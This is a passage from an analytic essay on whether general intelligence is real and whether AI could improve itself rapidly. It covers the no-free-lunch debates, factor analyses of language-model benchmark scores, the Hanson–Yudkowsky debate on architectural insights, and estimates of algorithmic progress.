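François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, brought the no-free-lunch theorems into the debate about self-improving AI. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that the theorems rule out general intelligence, because a problem-solving method only makes sense in relation to a particular problem. He added that every intelligent system we know is specialised. Human intelligence, in his view, is specialised for being human, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

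Yudkowsky's answer is MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial and its use against AI unpromising, and then compares several ways of predicting a coin. The most specialised always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead starts at 50% and learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives:

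P(heads next) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule will be close to the coin's true chance of heads, whether that is 73% or 7%. But the rule ignores the order of the flips. If the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated, it settles on a one-third chance of heads and so predicts tails every time, which is right two times out of three. A person soon spots the cycle and then predicts every flip correctly. An ideal predictor that weighted every program by its length, as Legg and Hutter weight environments, would eventually find any pattern that a short program can produce.

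Each of these methods succeeds in a wider range of ordered worlds than the one before. In a world of pure chance, they would do slightly worse than someone who always says 50%, but we don't live in such a world, and that person would still say 50% after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Yudkowsky argues that people are general in this limited sense. Unlike octopuses, we can work on the Moon, where natural selection never prepared us to live, because past experience is still a guide to the future there. He also expects that people at a control panel could learn to operate a robot octopus, as they learn to fly aeroplanes, whether or not a human brain could control a real octopus from inside its body.

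This is a convincing answer to the argument from the theorems, although the coin example involves only prediction, where mistakes do little harm. Chollet's other arguments don't depend on the theorems. He pointed out that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. According to Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he also held that most human intelligence is in our civilisation, and that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. Yudkowsky replies that children have always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could do without them. He adds that humans developed civilisation without outside teachers. He compares this with AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself for three days and became far better at Go than any human, without studying human games.

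Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer. A chemist, however clever, may have to wait weeks for an experiment to finish. Chollet could therefore be right that surroundings often limit what general intelligence can do, even if he is wrong that it is impossible.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute resumed in late 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, told *The Information Bottleneck* podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because they can't remember and search through enough possible moves.

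Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal here means good at every possible task, and doesn't refer to Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some extent in the tasks it learns. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

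LeCun is right that people aren't good at everything, but no system could be, so we learn little about people from this. Hassabis's argument from Turing machines sets too low a standard. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, including one that tries every possible answer in turn, and nobody would call the laptop generally intelligent for that reason. Goldblum and colleagues add that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do only a limited amount of computing on each input and can't hold unlimited text, though external memory might help. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better evidence, because it concerns what brains have done rather than what they could do with unlimited time.

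The two men disagree less than their language suggests. LeCun described intelligence on the same podcast as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which is useful for a very wide range of tasks. He has since put more emphasis on learning. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports LeCun's view that real intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports that his preferred replacement for artificial general intelligence is also about adapting. An ability to learn many things quickly would be enough for the fourth claim, whatever people call it.

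### What people still have to choose

The physical world determines which patterns there are to learn, but physical facts alone don't make any outcome a success. In Legg and Hutter's formula, every environment includes its own rewards, which in practice someone has to define. Natural selection may be the closest thing to a standard that nobody chose, and the octopus does well by that standard even though it can't do things humans can, such as travel to the Moon.

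Even in prediction, where forecasts can be checked against events, someone has to decide what to forecast. It is easy to predict the temperature of a room a minute from now, but practically impossible to predict the exact position of each air molecule. A test that gave every molecule the same weight as the temperature would make all predictors look almost equally bad. People leave out questions about individual molecules because the answers are of no use to them.

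Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores, then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second is ahead, with 936 against about 900. Neither agent is better until someone has specified how much later rewards count.

These choices sometimes make no difference. If one method does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, it scores at least as well overall under any set of weights. This never happens across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two policies that earn different rewards somewhere, each does better than the other in some environment. It can happen once the world rules out most of the possibilities. Suppose the owner of the chest fills the drawers from the right. With one,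 two or three drawers filled, searching from the right takes 1, 1 and 1 tries, while searching from the left takes 3, 2 and 1. Searching from the right is therefore never slower, whatever weight each arrangement gets.

Comparisons between minds are rarely that simple, since almost everyone is worse than Deep Blue at chess. Someone who cares only about chess under the standard rules should rank Deep Blue above Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997. But Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it. Any weighting of tasks that gives a fair share to other games, or to cooking and conversation, puts Kasparov first, and people with very different interests could agree on that ranking.

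## Whether one ability lies behind many test scores

An average over many tasks would put Kasparov above Deep Blue whether his advantage came from one capacity or from hundreds of separate skills. The fourth claim is that one capacity raises performance on most tasks, so a high average is not enough to establish it. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have such a capacity, mostly by studying how scores on different tests correlate. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

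### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose 200 people take ten tests. To put the tests on the same scale, a researcher subtracts each test's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1 and the total is 10. She then looks for the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, with weights whose squares add up to one. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by 10 is the share of the total that it explains. If each pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

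share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 55% of the variance with ten tests and 60% with five, so percentages from tables with different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable.

Factor analysis is a similar method, but it divides up only the variance that the tests share. A factor can therefore account for 75% of the shared variance but much less of the total. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often run the same calculation on same-sized tables of random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce.

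Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises later findings by psychologists. The first component of test scores typically explains 40–60% of their variance. The general factors from test collections that different people designed to measure different abilities correlate above 0.95. General intelligence also predicts job performance, education and health. Below g there are broad abilities, such as reasoning and accumulated knowledge, and below those there are narrower ones.

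This is objective structure in the sense used here, since anyone can find the pattern and predict with it, whatever they think of intelligence tests. But Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the idea that a single thing in the mind causes it. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested the brain's speed or a particular brain network.

### A general factor without a general ability

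The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any such cause. Imagine that a mind has 100 modules, and that their strengths vary independently from person to person and by the same amount. Each task uses 50 modules picked at random, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Two tasks will have about 25 modules in common, so:

correlation = modules in common / modules used = 25/50 = 0.5

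The first component of scores on ten of these tasks would explain about 55% of the variance, in the middle of the human range. Yet about nine times out of ten, no module would be common to all ten tasks. The total strength of all 100 modules would correlate with each task at about 0.7, and a psychologist could reasonably call that total general ability, though it would still be only a total. Strengthening one module by a standard deviation would raise scores by about 0.14 standard deviations on the half of the tasks that use it and would not change scores on the rest.

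Hanson used this point against Bostrom in 2014. He argued that because most mental tasks need many modules, there would be a general factor, g, even if the modules varied independently. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore can't cite g as proof that there is one place where a machine could improve its intelligence.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, in which separate abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading teaches her more words and more about the world. After some years, children who are ahead in one ability tend to be ahead in the others, even if the abilities were unrelated at first. This explanation would be more favourable to a self-improving machine than Thomson's, because raising one ability would eventually raise others. All three explanations fit the same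 table of correlations.

### Putting AI models on one scale

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Few models have scores on all of them, and a benchmark stops being informative once most new models get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is under a fifth of the possible combinations. They assume that a model's score depends on three numbers:

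score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Researchers can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The calculation does not use models' release dates or the amount of computing power developers used.

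Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does stretching the scale and reducing each α to match. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, as with temperature. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also replaces the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version that uses 41 benchmarks.

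Two of these, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so equal gains in points needn't be equal gains in ability. Epoch AI, however, says that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

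The index can't show that there is one ability, because its formula would give every model a single capability number even if Thomson's modules produced the scores. Ho and colleagues accept that the assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. How well the formula fits is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The capability number also predicts a measure from outside the table, METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. For models left out of the fitting, the capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

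The result still depends on which tests the index includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, much as the engineer's score changed when an observer listed some of her machine's states in finer detail.

### What the factor analyses find

Factor analyses of language models usually find a larger general factor than psychologists find in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that one factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. Four studies from 2026 report higher figures. Krakauer analysed models with scores on five older benchmarks in maths, science, programming and general knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* both used scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and Zhu included four benchmarks that imitate paid work.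 *AGC-Bench* tested creativity.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |

Zhu's 96 models are configurations, some of which are the same model set to reason for different lengths of time. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 95%, but covers only ten models and one field, cybersecurity, so it is weak evidence about general ability.

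Researchers agree less on how many further factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three are larger than chance would produce. Zhu points out that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that a factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set of tests for people, and AI systems may need a different one.

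The percentages also depend on seemingly minor choices. In Zhu's data, the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the shared variance. Keeping only one configuration of each model raises this to 90.2%, and using ranks instead of scores raises it to 94.5%. The evidence for a large general factor is strong, but its exact size is not very informative.

### Why models might improve at everything together

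In a school with pupils from five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with skill at arithmetic because older children tend to have bigger feet and know more arithmetic. Tables of AI models' test scores have the same problem, since they mix early models that are bad at most things with later ones that are good at most things. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu similarly adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. His margin of error for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the data don't establish that the share falls. These adjustments also remove real progress, because a general ability that grew steadily would look just like a trend over time.

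Model size is another possible explanation for why test scores correlate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied scores on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between them was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once he controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He argues that the dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variance, mostly stands in for size. In his preferred analysis, which includes size and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve, two large factors replace the dominant one, with 41% and 36%.

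However, his analysis with the S-shaped curve and without size gives almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. Size and a general ability are also not entirely competing explanations, because if enlarging a network improves nearly every skill, then size is a common cause of the scores. It is still unclear whether a larger network has more of one ability or simply more room for separate skills.

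Training data could have a similar effect. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A larger and cleaner collection contains more law, medicine and computer code, so a model trained on it could improve at all three without skill in one helping with the others. Comparing the scores of finished models can't distinguish this from a general ability, because the models' data, size and design all vary.

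Developers also choose what to improve. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do it all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. The contingent world is plausible because developers know which benchmarks people watch. Epoch AI acknowledges that some developers optimise for particular benchmarks, so its index may overestimate their models.

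*AI Cartography* (2026), which covers over 4,000 open models, provides some evidence that the developer matters. Differences between contributors account for 8–9% of the variance in scores, differences in architecture for 4–6%, and differences between the benchmarks themselves for 43–46%.

People also choose which tests and models go into the table. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a set of benchmarks can detect at most as many dimensions of ability as there are benchmarks, and fewer if the benchmarks overlap. A table of written exams could therefore show one large factor while missing any ability that no exam requires. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly suggests, based on its own 75% figure, that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

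Adding unusual tests is a natural response, and *AGC-Bench* partly does this by scoring creativity. After a statistical adjustment for reasoning ability, one factor still accounts for 76.8% of the variance in the creativity scores. The creative tasks therefore have something in common that the reasoning measure does not capture. It might be a separate creative ability, or general capability that the reasoning measure captured poorly.

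The choice of models probably matters at least as much. AlphaGo was better at Go than any person but couldn't attempt a chemistry question, so it isn't in any of these tables. Epoch AI's index requires scores on at least four benchmarks, which excludes most programs of this kind. Similarly, a study of decathletes would find few people who can throw a javelin but can't run. The general factor was found in models that developers built to do many things, and it needn't hold for every possible AI system.

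### Where abilities come apart

Even among general-purpose models, abilities are uneven. Epoch AI analysed benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component explained only about half of the variance in scores. This may be lower than in other studies because the benchmarks covered more varied tasks, including video, games and office work. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from similar models, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

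The second component was only about as large as random data might produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at understanding video and at very hard maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on tasks that take many steps, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

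Ho and colleagues found the same contrast by looking at where their formula's predictions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The unevenness is clearer when people are included on the scale, since some tests that are trivial for nearly everyone are hard for AI models.

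Zhu's data from July 2026 suggest that the extra dimensions are real but small. He hid one work-related benchmark at a time and tried to predict it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The simple average did better than the three factors when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall. The benchmarks of paid work didn't form a factor of their own.

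Krakauer makes the stronger claim that models are becoming more specialised. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024. He acknowledges that there were only four later models. The tests had also become too easy. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are partly luck, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

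He also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that the leftover scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But when five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's leftovers must add up to about zero. If the leftovers also vary by similar amounts across the tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. Hard maths still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming problems, which is more informative than the negative average.

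### Telling a cause from a summary

A capability score that predicts new test results might still only summarise many separate abilities. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen in training and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A correlation would help to rule out the possibility that developers had prepared for each test separately. The check is hard to do because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, and a correlation wouldn't by itself show that one ability causes the scores.

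A more direct test would change one ability and measure the others. Researchers could make several copies of a model, train one on chess problems and another on translating Latin, and give a third the same amount of ordinary extra training for comparison. They would then test all three on tasks that none of the training aimed at. The explanations predict different results:

| Why scores rise together | Expected effect of training on one task |
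|---|---|
| One common capacity | Any wide gains have the same pattern across other tasks, whatever the training was |
| Overlapping modules | Gains on tasks that use the improved modules, so chess and Latin help different tasks |
| Abilities that help one another grow | Small gains elsewhere at first, and larger ones after further general training |
| Separate work by developers | Little gain on anything else |

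A gain on one untrained task would not establish a common capacity, since overlapping modules would also produce it. Researchers would need to compare the whole pattern of gains across several kinds of training.

The history of AI provides rougher evidence for both of Epoch AI's worlds. Training on Go taught AlphaGo nothing else. But training language models to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks, without separate training for each task. Developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries. This suggests they don't expect general training to be enough, although Epoch AI notes that the specialised training might itself improve other skills.

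Which explanation is right affects how a machine could improve itself. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, argues that Bostrom switches between two meanings of intelligence. On the post's reading, he means the ability to do everything people can do when he says that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at designing AI, but he treats intelligence as a single quantity when he says that it would then grow exponentially. If intelligence is a collection of different abilities, the post argues, there may be no single quantity that could grow this way.

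A commenter replies that the single quantity is beside the point, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. That is correct. By Thomson's arithmetic, strengthening each of a machine's 100 modules by 0.14 standard deviations would raise its performance on every task by one standard deviation. No single change would do this, but nothing would rule it out. Epoch AI expects much the same in the contingent world, where developers could keep raising every benchmark score as long as they could pay for each gain separately. A machine that worked only on AI research would need to strengthen just the 50 modules that research uses.

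## Whether general ability rests on a few insights or many details

A machine could strengthen those 50 modules one at a time, but that would be slow if each needed its own research project. The first half of the fifth claim is that a few general changes can improve many abilities together, which would be quicker. The second half, that an AI could find such changes for itself with sustained returns, is a separate issue.

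Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in person in June 2011, at an event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that whoever gets an intelligence explosion first will quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. He led the vote 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. In his write-up, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are.

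Hanson accepts that Yudkowsky's conclusion could follow if the insights were powerful enough. Suppose a team finds an insight that works only in a mind rebuilt to use it, so humans can't benefit from it directly. The team builds an AI around it, and the AI finds the next insight sooner than all the other teams combined. After several rounds, the AI learns so well that within weeks it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world. Hanson doesn't count the ordinary advantages of software over brains, such as code that can edit itself, because every competing team would have them too.

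### People, chimpanzees and science

Hanson lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking such insights exist, one of which is the general factor in human test scores. Hanson replies that the factor could come from people with different talents having children together, from abilities that support one another, or from some resource in brain chemistry that affects the whole brain. He sees little reason to think that people with high IQs have a piece of brain architecture that others lack. This is a good reply, because variation among brains built to one plan is weak evidence of what a different plan could do. But if a general resource does explain the factor, adding more of it would raise most abilities together without any new architecture.

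Yudkowsky also points to the many specific mistakes people make in reasoning, which suggest that a better design than evolution's is possible. Hanson answers that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use, and that it isn't clear these biases do people much harm in real choices. Cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable, but he doesn't count that as an architectural insight.

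Two more of the reasons are that humans dominate the planet and that no chimpanzee can work as a scientist, though chimpanzee brains are much like ours. Hanson attributes these differences to culture. Language let people pass on accurately what they had learned, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. In his view, culture brings little benefit until it passes some threshold, after which discoveries accumulate. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to share in the gains, whereas human latecomers to farming and industry could copy those who had started earlier.

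As for science, Hanson says that people with low IQs can't work at the top of human society either, though nobody thinks they have a different architecture. He also says that chimpanzees seem clever enough for some simple jobs but, like most animals, refuse to take orders. This refusal explains why nobody employs chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain why they can't learn algebra. His account of culture is more convincing, but it doesn't entirely support his position, because if a small change in brains let one species cross a threshold and dominate the planet, a small change in software might do something similar. His position requires that no such threshold remains, or that many competitors would cross it together.

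Yudkowsky's fifth reason is that people invented science, which then brought progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson replies that science is a community that needed enough people in contact with one another, not a change in anyone's brain, and that earlier attempts were probably too small. The last reason is that researchers trying to build general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content. Hanson answers that they are a small group, that most AI researchers collect small insights, and that universities discourage the large team projects needed to combine a lot of content. This last reason is weak because people can work hard on an idea that turns out to be wrong.

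### Many good modules

Hanson gives five reasons of his own for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. Research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many others to support them, and intelligence is about as widely useful as anything could be. He also argues from history that whatever was new in the first humans raised the growth rate of the population they could support, as farming and industry did later, but didn't immediately raise its size. He therefore thinks the important changes were better ways of spreading innovations.

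The other three reasons come from AI itself. Older researchers told Hanson's generation that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones. Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko had the architecture that Yudkowsky most admired, concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and he went on to build CYC, a huge store of facts. And most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods harder, or when a team combined many small contributions. Hanson's example was Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

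In his 2014 essay, Hanson developed this into an argument about modules. Because software is fragile, he argued, much of the work of improving it is writing new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different conditions. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He wrote that since intelligence is only a name for having many good modules, "there's no one place to improve it". To become much better at learning, a project would have to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

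He compares people who expect one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. A reader of the essay replied with the example of the shipping container. Ships, lorries and ports already existed, and world trade changed when Malcolm McLean made the box the unit of transport. The container is a fair example of a general insight, although most of the gains came only after ports installed cranes and companies agreed on the size of the box.

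The module argument has a more serious gap. It is strongest if somebody has to write each module separately. If a single learning procedure produces them all, improving that procedure could improve every module, and there would be one place to improve intelligence after all. Hanson couldn't rule this out from experience, because he had left AI research about twenty years before he wrote the essay.

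### Can history test the theory?

In June 2008, Yudkowsky used optimisation to explain which changes in the history of life mattered most. The genes that natural selection improves rarely improve selection in turn. He named cells, DNA and sex as exceptions because they changed how selection worked. Human brains have likewise improved many things without redesigning brains. An AI that could rewrite itself down to its machine code would not have this limitation, so he expected its progress to look completely different from anything in Earth's history.

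Hanson called this view "meta-level determinism" in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He took it to mean that growth depends most on which process is doing the optimising (natural selection, brains with culture, or AI), less on improvements to how that process works, such as sex or writing, and least on ordinary inventions. If so, growth should have sped up most when human culture began, and less with writing and science.

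Hanson thought the record showed otherwise. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. He considered these jumps in growth rate, of about 250 times and 65 times, comparable to the one that came with the first humans. He doubted that writing and scientific thinking had caused them. Few early farmers could write, and writing did little to help anyone grow food. He thought industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large enough economy to support them.

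In *Should you expect more speciation after the invention of sex, or less*, Yudkowsky replied that such predictions are hard to derive. Sex lets selection combine useful mutations from different parents, which might lead to more species. But interbreeding also keeps a population mixed, which makes it harder for one species to split into two. The number of species could therefore fall even though selection had become more powerful. He similarly objected to population and economic output as measures because they don't track optimisation. For example, the engineers who put people on the Moon hit an extremely small target but had little effect on the number of people alive.

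He also said that he needed only a loose fit to history. Predicting the doubling time of the next period of growth requires precise data, but rough data are enough to ask whether there should be fossil rabbits from before animals existed. He thought they were also enough to ask whether optimisation curves fall in the narrow range that would give a smooth transition to advanced AI.

Yudkowsky is right that output and optimisation are different quantities, but he has no measure to replace Hanson's. Nobody has calculated how many bits natural selection produced before and after sexual reproduction evolved, and any such figure would depend on the chosen ordering and baseline. History therefore can't refute his theory or do much to support it. Hanson's test is also weak, because it relies on only a few transitions and historians still dispute their causes. Even if he is right that spreading innovations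 was the key to all of them, an AI might still find a new way to spread them.

### Momentum or fitness

A powerful general insight might come from a general theory of intelligence, and in 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what kind of theory people should expect. Momentum has a simple, exact definition, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of evolutionary fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because that would require describing nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought that many people in AI safety treated intelligence as if it were like momentum, an outlook he called realism about rationality. He suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, since both brains and neural networks are messy.

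Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, thought the comparison was unfair to fitness. Biologists can define fitness as an organism's expected number of descendants, and they have good mathematical models of how it changes. She argued that nobody should expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one continent among countless others, but we do expect fairly simple physics to explain which coastlines are possible. A human brain may be as irregular as Africa's coastline, and a theory of minds in general could still be simple. She expected such a theory to help engineers in the way that complexity theory helps programmers. Programmers can't get the best algorithm for a problem from complexity theory, but they can sometimes use it to show that no fast one exists.

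Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one about n^2.4. Kosoy answered that there may be a simple best method or an endless series of ever longer programs, each a little faster than the last. She thought a theory could show which is true, and the same could hold for intelligence. If intelligence is like the endless series, she expects human-level AI to take much longer, because evolution's search used enormous resources that people can't easily match. There would then be a good theory of intelligence, but Hanson would still be right that general ability rests on many details.

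Abram Demski, then at MIRI, agreed with Ngo that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but didn't think this mattered much. Biologists value the theory of evolution, which includes the concept of fitness, and he wanted an equivalent theory for minds. A critic in the same discussion replied that people can build only one step beyond an imprecise theory. Programmers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because each layer beneath it is almost perfectly reliable. The critic thought a theory like that of fitness would be too far removed from real AI systems to support so many layers.

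Ngo later split his question into how lawlike the best description of intelligence in practice will turn out to be, and whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, as perfect rationality. He said that "perfect fitness" makes no sense, even though fitness does, and suspected the same of perfect rationality. Demski replied that much of his field's work was an attempt to get away from that ideal and describe reasoners with limited computing power.

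Answering either question wouldn't settle how large the remaining improvements are. Thermodynamics sets an exact upper limit on a steam engine's efficiency, but engineers needed many detailed improvements to get near it, and they had built useful engines before the theory existed. Scott Alexander's reply to the charge of Platonism also applies here, since a change can make a system better at most tasks even if intelligence has no essence and no exact theory. The "bitter lesson" in his title is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge of a particular field. That is a claim about what has worked, and the recent history of language models is a good test of it.

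### Where the efficiency came from

Researchers often measure progress in AI software by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data from hundreds of published models and estimated a improvement of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. This figure doesn't show whether the improvement came from one large idea or many small ones.

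In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed score. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions. Even with other researchers' estimates for untested changes included, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

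The explanation they propose is that some changes are worth more in larger models. They compared two types of network at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, which reads text in order while keeping a running memory and was the standard choice before 2017. The other was the transformer, which can relate any part of a text directly to any other. For each type they fitted a curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

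The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and 1.9 is their estimate of the part that no model could remove. C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and A is a constant. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the loss falls, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. If C is now the transformer's computation, the LSTM needs more to reach the same loss by a factor proportional to:

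C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 times for an easy target and 29 times for a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017, the exponent hardly changed, at 0.089. They then extended the curves to the amount of computation in large training runs of 2023:

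| Change | Estimated saving | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The savings multiply, so the last column gives them in doublings, much as optimisation power is measured in bits. The second row refers to a correction in how developers used their computation. Influential advice from 2020 led them to put most of any increase into larger models, but research in 2022 found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size.

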